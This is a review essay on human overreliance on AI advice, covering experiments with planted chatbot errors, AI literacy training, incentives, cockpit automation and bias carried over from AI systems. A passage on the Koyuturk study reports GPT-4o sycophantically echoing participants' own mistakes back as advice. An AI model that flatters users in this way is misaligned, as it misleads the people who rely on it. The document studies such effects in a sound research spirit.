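Perhaps 15 minutes is too short. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

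Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so few doctors seem to have stopped using it because of the errors.

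The trial can't show whether the training worked, because all the doctors received it. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points overall, which would mean the training halved the loss, or the same 14, which would mean it made no difference. Measuring the benefit of training would require comparing trained and untrained doctors, with some in each group given sound advice and others flawed advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 doctors, also had no untrained group.

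The 14-point gap is also hard to interpret because the comparison group received error-free advice. A doctor who recognised every planted error, ignored it and diagnosed those patients unaided would still tend to score lower than a colleague whom ChatGPT had given the right answers. Some of the gap may therefore reflect missing help rather than harm from the errors, and the trial had no group without AI advice to separate the two. Many trained doctors probably did follow some of the errors, since the gap is large, but the trial doesn't establish how much of it was due to automation bias.

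Good training would have to help people notice AI's influence and judge whether it makes their answers better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by AI than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that AI had changed their answers but couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement.

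### Experiments that compare taught and untaught people

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The other was longer and also explained how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real errors. The students then received eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Half of the solutions were wrong.

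Students who had read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong solutions, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37 per cent of the correct solutions, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, and this difference was statistically significant. If anything, the lesson made students worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, since those who were taught accepted correct solutions only about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for the untaught students.

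However, the experiment had only 36 students, so it could have missed a large benefit. The interval for wrong solutions runs from a reduction of about 27 points to an increase of about 13. The procedure may also have made caution look like a mistake. Students who declined ChatGPT's solution had to choose from four other answers, with ChatGPT's removed. If they had declined a correct solution because they wanted to work out the puzzle themselves, they could no longer give the correct answer.

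Other experiments had better results. Puppart and Aru cite two of them. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on a model's wrong answers after reading that the model performs worse on unfamiliar data. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, describes a similar result from Chiang and Yin, in which people who had taken lessons on machine learning relied on models that performed well and were cautious when the output was uncertain or flawed.

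One plausible reason for the difference is that some lessons tell people when to be careful. Someone who learns that a model does badly on unfamiliar data can check whether their case is unfamiliar, which they couldn't do if they had learned only that ChatGPT makes mistakes. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, an Australian trial by Ayre, Taba and colleagues with 592 adults, fits this explanation. It used a short animation or a set of images to teach people about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask the riskier questions averaged 3.12 without a lesson, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Their intention to ask the less risky ones didn't change. The effect was selective, but intending not to ask a risky question is different from judging an answer well.

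### Practice in checking

Teaching people facts about AI may do less than having them practise with it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. Pupils first learned how language models work and fail. They then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

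Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent among pupils who had not. The two groups hardly differed on the complete prompts. When workshop pupils accepted a deficient prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for the others. The workshop pupils also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Unlike Puppart and Aru's students, they had apparently become more discerning rather than more critical of everything.

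Their final answers improved only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.4 points out of 20. The school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomizing individual pupils, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If those were mostly weaker or less interested pupils, their absence would make the workshop seem more effective than it was. Even so, this study is the best evidence that teaching can increase checking, the part of a user's stance that experimenters find hardest to control.

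More checking doesn't guarantee better conclusions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. GPT-4o often repeated participants' own mistakes back to them as advice. Between two rounds of this task, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for prompting, and the other learned to keep their assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

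After the training against sycophancy, the assistant was less likely to repeat a participant's mistake at the same place in the ranking. But it repeated mistakes in some form about as often as before, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show whether the basic lesson helped.

Practice may also help only if people find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model that had been wrong in the last four rounds persuaded people as readily as one that had been right, unless participants learned the correct answers. People seldom get this feedback when they use an assistant day to day, and a question like road charges may have no correct answer.

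### People who already know about AI

Another way to study AI literacy is to ask whether people who know more about AI are harder to influence. The results can be misleading because those people may also be more educated, more confident or more interested in the topic being discussed.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or stayed neutral. Unlike most of the experiments on teaching, this one measured opinions before and after the conversation. The topics were little known, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Participants also divided a city's budget. The biased chatbots shifted both their opinions and their budgets. For example, Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage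 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

Afterwards, participants said whether they knew more or less about AI than most people. Fisher and colleagues conclude that knowing more about AI was weakly associated with being influenced less, and they suggest educating users. However, only one of about a dozen comparisons was significant at the usual level. In that comparison, Democrats who said they knew more moved less towards the conservative side on topics that conservatives tend to favour. Two comparisons on the budget came close to significance.

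Even that one result may not measure influence. The researchers say they added knowledge to their model as a control variable, which would compare more and less knowledgeable people across all three chatbots combined. A smaller move to the right would mean less influence for a Democrat who had talked with the conservative chatbot, but more for one who had talked with the liberal chatbot. Testing whether knowledge changes a chatbot's influence requires an interaction term between knowledge and the chatbot's slant.

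Recognising the slant did not detectably help either. Slightly more than half of the people with a biased chatbot said it was biased, and their opinions moved about as much as the others' did. Fisher and colleagues note that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Participants also gave this answer after the conversation, so the chatbot could have influenced whether they called it biased.

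Puppart and Aru cite a much stronger correlation from a study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. This was a difference in reliance, and it doesn't show that a course would make clinicians rely less on the AI. Familiarity may come with other things, such as specialist experience, that make clinicians more independent.

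People who rate their own knowledge of AI highly don't reliably show better judgement when using it. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking didn't predict how carefully they used the chatbot or how well they did. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. A course that mainly makes people feel knowledgeable could therefore make some of them less inclined to check the AI's answers.

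### Inoculation, and how long lessons last

Psychologists have a longer tradition of teaching people to resist persuasion, which they call inoculation. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation so that they can resist stronger forms later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it in lessons on AI. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, who found that inoculation also protects against arguments that the lesson did not mention. This would be useful against chatbots, since no teacher can anticipate everything a chatbot might say. But no controlled trial has tested the proposal yet. LLMimic, whose players see manipulative messages and help to produce persuasive ones, is probably the closest thing to a test so far.

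Recognising manipulation may also not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that alerts users to manipulative chatbots, describes five studies with 7,286 participants. Inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, but not at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from fixed material such as posts and videos. In a conversation, a chatbot can mix manipulation with useful information, and the user has to respond as it happens.

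Hardly anyone has measured how long lessons about AI protect people. LLMimic players encountered the persuasive agent in the same session, and Puppart and Aru's students did the puzzles right after reading the text. Clerc and colleagues tested people two days after a workshop, which appears to be the longest gap after which teaching has changed how people use a chatbot, but they did not measure changes in opinion. The effects of inoculation generally fade with time, though reminders can prolong them. If the effects of lessons about AI fade in the same way, a single course at school would do little for adults who use an assistant every day.

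## Trust, thinking habits and incentives when a chatbot gives wrong answers

People who already distrust AI or prefer to work things out for themselves may not need a lesson about it. Questions with a correct answer are good for testing whether these traits protect them, because researchers can make a chatbot answer wrongly and count how often people accept the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 people.

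### A question with a tempting wrong answer

The questions came from a reworded version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. A question of the same type is: if a sandwich and a drink cost $11 together, and the sandwich costs $10 more than the drink, what does the drink cost? The tempting answer is $1, but then the sandwich would cost $11 and the two together $12. If the drink costs d dollars, then d + (d + 10) = 11, so the drink costs 50 cents. Finding the right answer takes some algebra or patience, but anyone can rule out $1 with simple addition.

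In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a university laboratory. A third of them worked alone. The rest could use OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

People who worked alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Access to it raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 14 points (the abstract says 15) when it was wrong. Participants opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the questions, so the effect on those who consulted it must have been larger. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 per cent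 of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 among people working alone. This 12-point rise was more than was warranted, since the chatbot's right and wrong answers together improved accuracy by only about 5 points. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

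### How much of this was surrender

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a limited task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

The chatbot caused fewer errors than you would expect from the finding that people followed four out of five of its wrong answers. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many people would have given anyway. For every 100 questions on which the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. They made about 14 more errors than people working alone, who got 54 out of 100 wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when participants didn't open it, only about a third of the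 wrong answers they took from it replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given.

The researchers also didn't observe how much people scrutinised the answers. They counted it as surrender whenever someone adopted a wrong answer, and as offloading whenever someone rejected a wrong answer and then gave the right one. By these definitions, across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong surrendered in 73.2 per cent of cases and offloaded in 19.7 per cent. In the other 7.1 per cent, they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

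By this count, someone would have surrendered if they had already arrived at $1 and asked the chatbot to confirm it, or if they tried to check its answer and made a mistake. Someone who ignored the chatbot's answer and did the algebra would count as having offloaded, although they had delegated nothing. The figures measure overreliance well, but they don't show how little people thought.

### Who resisted

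After the questions, participants rated their trust in AI and their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thought. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers only measured these traits, so the results indicate who resists wrong answers but not whether changing a trait would make someone more resistant.

Trust was strongly associated with following wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following one by 3.47 (1.79 to 6.73). If someone with average trust follows 80 per cent of wrong answers, someone one standard deviation higher in trust would follow about 93 per cent, and someone one standard deviation lower about 54 per cent.

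Part of this association could reflect reverse causation, because participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, and anyone who had caught it making a mistake had good reason to trust it less. Measuring trust beforehand would have avoided this problem.

Fluid intelligence had a similarly strong association in the opposite direction. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.23 times the odds of following a wrong answer (0.12 to 0.44). In the second experiment, which had different participants, Shaw and Nave looked at how often people followed the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Trust predicted this strongly, but fluid intelligence did not. This suggests that people with low trust resist the chatbot's answers in general, while people with higher fluid intelligence are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, because someone who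 can solve the sandwich problem can tell which answers to reject.

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy hard thinking, mattered less. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it used the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, though, they were not reliably less likely to follow its wrong answers. In the pooled data, each additional standard deviation in need for cognition multiplied the odds ratio for the effect of the chatbot's being right or wrong by 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), a small reduction. Need for cognition may mainly affect whether people ask for help.

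In the second and third experiments, Shaw and Nave also separated people who used the chatbot at least twice from "Independents", who used it once or never. The Independents did about as well when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, as expected of people who rarely looked at its answers. Because participants chose how often to use the chatbot, these results can't show how independence would affect anyone else.

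### Hurrying people

The second experiment randomly limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on the one question each participant answered without the chatbot.

People who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3 per cent of its wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6 per cent without it. If understanding a claim begins with accepting it, as Gilbert holds, the figure should have been higher under time pressure. The result agrees with the finding by Trouche and colleagues that people discount advice just as much when hurried. However, people who ran out of time may have been unable to enter an answer they wanted to accept, which could have hidden an increase.

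Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender in the pooled data (p = .044), but they compared surrender only with offloading, which leaves out people who rejected a wrong answer and then gave a different wrong answer. Under time pressure, the share of these people rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent, while the share who rejected the chatbot's answer and got the question right fell by about 12 points to 6.2 per cent. Surrender can therefore have risen by only about 4 points. Time pressure apparently made people worse at finding the right answer without making them much more willing to accept a wrong one.

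### Paying people and telling them when they are wrong

In the third experiment, 450 people answered the questions online. About half, chosen at random, earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the payments nor the feedback.

Payment and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, and the share of its right answers that they followed from 87.6 to 92.2 per cent. Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, an effect that has not yet been shown for any of the warnings about persuasive chatbots.

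The results for accuracy are less impressive as evidence that the chatbot lost influence.

| Correct answers | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference between right and wrong chatbot | 37.8 points | 35.5 points |

The last row shows the effect of the chatbot being right rather than wrong. This effect was almost the same with and without payment and feedback, and the test for an interaction was far from significant (p = .609), so there is no clear evidence that payment and feedback moderated it. A wrong chatbot lowered people's performance, compared with having no help, by about 19 points with payment and feedback and about 12 without them, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

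Rejections of wrong answers doubled, but the difference between scores with a right chatbot and scores with a wrong one did not shrink overall. Payment and feedback raised both scores because they made people better at the questions in general. Independents, who rarely used the chatbot, improved from 44.7 to 64.6 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the difference did narrow, from about 50 points to 44.

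Payment may give people a reason to check, while feedback may show them that the chatbot makes mistakes and that their own first thoughts are unreliable. Participants received both or neither, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested payment, apparently without feedback. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the language model they used nearly always got wrong. Three experiments with about 2,500 people randomly varied whether people had access to the AI's advice and whether they were paid. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

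Two experiments reminded people of the payment at every question. People without AI advice got about 27 per cent right whether or not they were offered the payment. Among people with AI advice, the payment raised accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent in one experiment and from 7 to 14 per cent in the other, which reduced the harm done by the advice by about a third. An earlier experiment, which mentioned the payment only once, did not find that the payment's effect depended on whether people had AI advice.

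Payment probably moderated the effect here, and not in Shaw and Nave's experiment, because effort helps less with this kind of question. Thinking harder can help a person work out the price of a drink, but not the details of a uniform they don't remember. Payment could still make people less willing to accept the AI's answer. Some may also have looked up the details elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not record. Even when paid, people who had the AI's advice did much worse than people who didn't.

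### Accountability in the cockpit

Psychologists studied similar behaviour in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right but the monitor sometimes made mistakes. In 100 events, it missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

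Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, which they could have detected by looking at the gauges or the map. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the results "should set off alarm bells". Despite the errors caused by automation bias, the monitor improved overall performance: students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

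Skitka then used written scenarios to find out why people follow wrong instructions. In one, students had to decide which of two aircraft engines to shut down when the computer indicated a problem with one and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The scenario gave them both readings and stated how reliable each source was. Students generally chose the more reliable source, whether or not it was the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed the monitor because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had compared the two and trusted the monitor more.

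In another simulator experiment, students told that they must verify every instruction did not follow significantly fewer wrong instructions than students with ordinary training, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. But explaining the two errors that automation tends to cause reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

The group also tried accountability, the expectation of having to answer for one's decisions, as a remedy. Marcoccia and colleagues summarise research from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on automation and followed fewer wrong recommendations. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. The students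 made more errors when the aid was right 60 per cent of the time than when it was right 80 per cent of the time, but accountability eliminated this difference.

Accountability may do less for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, like the association with trust. Careful pilots probably both feel responsible and check their instruments. Airline work may also make most pilots feel accountable already, leaving little for an experimenter to add.

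Accountability and payment both give people a reason to check a chatbot's answers without telling them which are wrong. But people who are held accountable may have to defend how they reached a decision, so a lucky guess is less useful to them. Feedback does tell people which answers were wrong. It probably contributed to the result of Shaw and Nave's experiment, since in the earlier study of a consistently wrong model, only people who learned the correct answers became harder to persuade. Nobody seems to have compared accountability, payment and feedback using the same chatbot.

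### When deferring is reasonable

People who usually get good answers from an assistant have a reason to accept the next one without checking it. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when a system is more accurate than its user. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) points out that people who work with a system much better than they are may lower performance by interfering with it. Managers and other observers may also blame them for a bad outcome even when they were right to trust the system. Holding them accountable could therefore encourage them to reject the system's advice needlessly.

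Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time can raise or lower a person's score, depending on how well they would do alone. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly, so someone of average ability who blindly followed the chatbot would have scored about 50 per cent. With payment and feedback, people working alone averaged 64 per cent, so blindly following the chatbot would have lowered the average person's score by about 14 points.

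The deference looks careless because the answers were easy to check. Suppose Maya gets 46 per cent of such questions right alone, accepts every chatbot answer that passes a check and solves the rest herself. She would score about 73 per cent (50 per cent from the chatbot's right answers, plus 46 per cent of the other half). Ruling out the tempting wrong answer should raise her score further. But if she expected the chatbot to be right 99 per cent of the time, she would have expected to gain almost nothing by checking. It was natural to expect this, since the researchers had to instruct the chatbot to make these mistakes.

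Participants with feedback had less excuse, because they could notice the high error rate. Suppose Maya thinks her chatbot is either reliable, and right 95 per cent of the time, or unreliable, and right half the time. She starts out thinking it is ten times as likely to be reliable. She follows it on four questions and learns that two of its answers were wrong. The chance of exactly two errors in four is 6 × 0.05² × 0.95², or 1.4 per cent, with a reliable chatbot and 6 × 0.5⁴, or 37.5 per cent, with an unreliable one. The result is about 28 times as likely with an unreliable chatbot, so she should now think hers is nearly three times as likely to be unreliable as reliable.

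Participants with payment and feedback still followed 58 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it. Some of these answers came early, before participants had seen much feedback. Someone who consulted the chatbot on half of the six questions where it was available would have seen only three of its answers, which is not many to judge it by.

Whether it was sensible to defer to the chatbot on the film questions depends on what people could know. Most participants could hardly have noticed the errors without another source, because a false statement about a uniform contains no sign that it is false, and they apparently received no feedback. By contrast, people could have worked out in seconds that the drink doesn't cost $1. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the film questions to several leading models, all of them failed on the hardest one but often got the others right,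 so someone used to those models had good reason to expect a correct answer. The fact that the advice was usually wrong therefore doesn't rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does.

### Did people believe the answers?

Participants who wanted to finish quickly could have submitted the chatbot's answers without caring whether they were true, especially when accuracy earned them nothing. The rise in confidence suggests that many believed the answers, but in the first two experiments people rated their confidence only once, for all their answers. In the third, they rated each answer separately. Confidence averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 when it was not, and people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

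The film experiments provide stronger evidence of belief. People without AI advice rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, and people with it at 75.9, although the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. People could also say they didn't know. In the first experiment, they did so on 36 per cent of the questions without AI advice but only 6 per cent with it.

Paid participants won or lost 10 cents on each question they answered, so answering made financial sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, those without AI answered 79 per cent of the questions, even though their average confidence was only 37.7. People will evidently bet 10 cents on a guess they don't believe, so the confidence ratings are better evidence of what people believe than the answers are.

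Neither team tested whether the beliefs lasted. People who adopt an answer without thinking about it may soon forget it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses cognitive surrender to explain why students who used generative AI for maths problems retained less knowledge. If Shaw and Nave's participants retained as little, a wrong answer would have affected their score but not their later beliefs.

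Testing participants again a week later, without the chatbot, could settle this. They would answer the same questions and new ones of the same type. If those who had received a wrong answer to the sandwich problem said $1 more often than those who had received the right one, the chatbot would have changed what they believed. It would have changed how they reason if they made the same error more often on a new problem, such as one about a hat and a scarf.

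## Judging for oneself before seeing the AI's answer

A chatbot's wrong answer does more harm if people keep giving it after they stop using the chatbot. Most studies of reliance don't check for this, but a few have removed a misleading AI system partway through a task and let people continue alone. Although these studies mostly use pictures instead of opinions, they come closer to measuring belief shift than studies that count accepted answers. They also help assess the common advice to work out one's own answer before looking at the AI's.

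### Errors that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 dark and light cells, and a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. Half of the participants learned the opposite rule, so that the colours couldn't explain the results. Some participants also saw a recommendation above each sample, supposedly from an AI system. The recommendations were right except on samples with 40 per cent dark cells, which the AI always labelled positive although most of their cells were visibly light.

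In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, including ten of the kind the AI got wrong. The 85 students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten, compared with 0.69 for the 84 without it (p < 0.001).

The second experiment tested whether the errors would last. After 60 samples, the AI was removed and all 199 participants classified another 25 alone. The third experiment, with 197 people, tested whether working alone first would protect people from the errors, as Vicente and Matute expected. Everyone classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Half started with the AI and half without it. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

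| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Working alone first did not protect people from errors while they had the AI. Their error rate was 7 per cent when they worked alone, so they clearly knew how to do the task, but it rose to 37 per cent once they had the AI, the same rate as among people who had it from the start. In this experiment, 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

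The errors also persisted without the AI. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI later made over three times as many of these errors without it as people who had never used it (p = 0.004). In Experiment 3, people's error rate hardly fell when they stopped using the AI. We don't know whether working alone first reduces this carry-over, because the group that started alone never worked alone again after seeing the AI.

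Some people who started with the AI apparently learned to call nearly balanced samples positive. In the second phase of Experiment 3, people who had started with the AI misclassified 33 per cent of the samples with 40 per cent dark cells, but only 1 per cent of those with 60 per cent dark cells. Carelessness can't explain these lasting errors, because both kinds of sample are equally close to even and someone who had stopped looking properly would have got both wrong. When shown five new samples in which the colours were exactly equal, people who had started with the AI called 3.72 of them positive on average, compared with 2.65 among people who had not yet seen the AI. The spread of the scores implies that some people repeated most of the AI's errors while others repeated hardly any.

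It is unclear whether participants' beliefs changed. They may have come to see the samples as darker, or concluded that the rule had an exception the AI knew about. Either would be a change in factual judgement. But they may also have kept giving the same answer out of habit, without thinking about whether it was true.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, again found that the errors persisted once people worked unaided. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, then tested whether a warning reduces this carry-over. In one experiment, they told some participants that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. When these people later worked without the AI, they misclassified 7 per cent of the critical samples, compared with 19 per cent among people who had received no information about its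 accuracy. In two other experiments, they warned some participants only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In one, unaided error rates were roughly 14 per cent with the warning and 28 per cent without it. In the other, they were roughly 15 per cent with the warning, 24 per cent without it, and 6 per cent among people who had never had the AI.

In that last experiment, unwarned people made significantly more unaided errors than people who had never had the AI, and warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked. But it doesn't show that warned and unwarned people differed, and the direct comparison between them was not significant. Still, warned people made fewer errors than unwarned people in all three experiments, and in the second the difference across the whole task was clear (p = 0.005), so the warnings probably did help. General notices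 about mistakes have done little against persuasive or plausible text. They may do more here because anyone who doubts a recommendation can check it against the sample.

### Answering first, 300 times

Vicente and Matute's participants saw the sample and the AI's recommendation together, so even those who had practised alone never had to commit to a judgement before seeing the recommendation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) required people to answer before seeing the AI's response every time.

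Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad. An initial group of 50 people called 53 per cent of the sets sad, a slight bias. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI model on those answers, and the model exaggerated the bias, calling about 65 per cent sad. Another 50 people then judged 150 sets alone and 300 with the model. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, then saw the model's and could change theirs.

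Participants switched their answers on 32.7 per cent of the occasions when the model disagreed with them. In a separate experiment, people with no partner changed their answers only 4 per cent of the time. Switching shows reliance on the model, but Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the model's view of that set. Participants had called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad when working alone. When they worked with the model, they called 56.3 per cent of the sets sad in their first answers, and 61.4 per cent in the last 50 sets. By then they had taken on about three-quarters of the model's bias, even though they had judged every set for themselves before seeing its answer.

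Other groups of 50 had human partners, or received false information about who their partner was.

| Actual partner | Supposed partner | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in first answers of "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Switching depended mostly on what people believed about their partner. The rise in "more sad" answers also depended on who the partner really was, because the human partners were much less biased than the model and called only about 55 per cent of the sets sad. Averaged over the whole session, people who thought they had an AI partner took on roughly 40 to 50 per cent of that partner's bias, compared with about 20 to 25 per cent for people who thought they had a human partner. These percentages are very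 rough because each group had only 50 people and the human partners' answers showed so little bias. But Glickman and Sharot's own analysis also found that the label affected how the bias developed over time (p = 0.026).

This is one of the few results in which a randomly assigned part of stance changed people's own later judgements, not just their acceptance of advice. The label presumably worked through trust. The result also shows why reliance is a poor measure of belief shift. People with a human partner labelled as AI switched nearly twice as often as people with an AI partner labelled as human, but their own judgements didn't change any more.

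Learning from an AI partner can also improve judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. They gave their own estimates and decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer before seeing it. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by 2 points. Among 50 other people who worked with it for longer, it raised estimates by 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased and accurate algorithms had equal influence by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but participants underestimated the biased one's influence, believing that the accurate one had influenced them more.

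A third experiment tested something closer to a social belief. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six people, differing in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at images of financial managers made by the AI image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85 per cent of these images showed white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 per cent, while in a control group that looked at abstract patterns it fell from 28 to 27 per cent. The shift occurred even though everyone had stated their own judgement before seeing any AI image. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects lasted.

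### Why answering first did not stop the drift

Forming a view first could build skill, so that people recognise a wrong answer. It could also give them something to compare the AI's answer with, so that a disagreement makes them look again.

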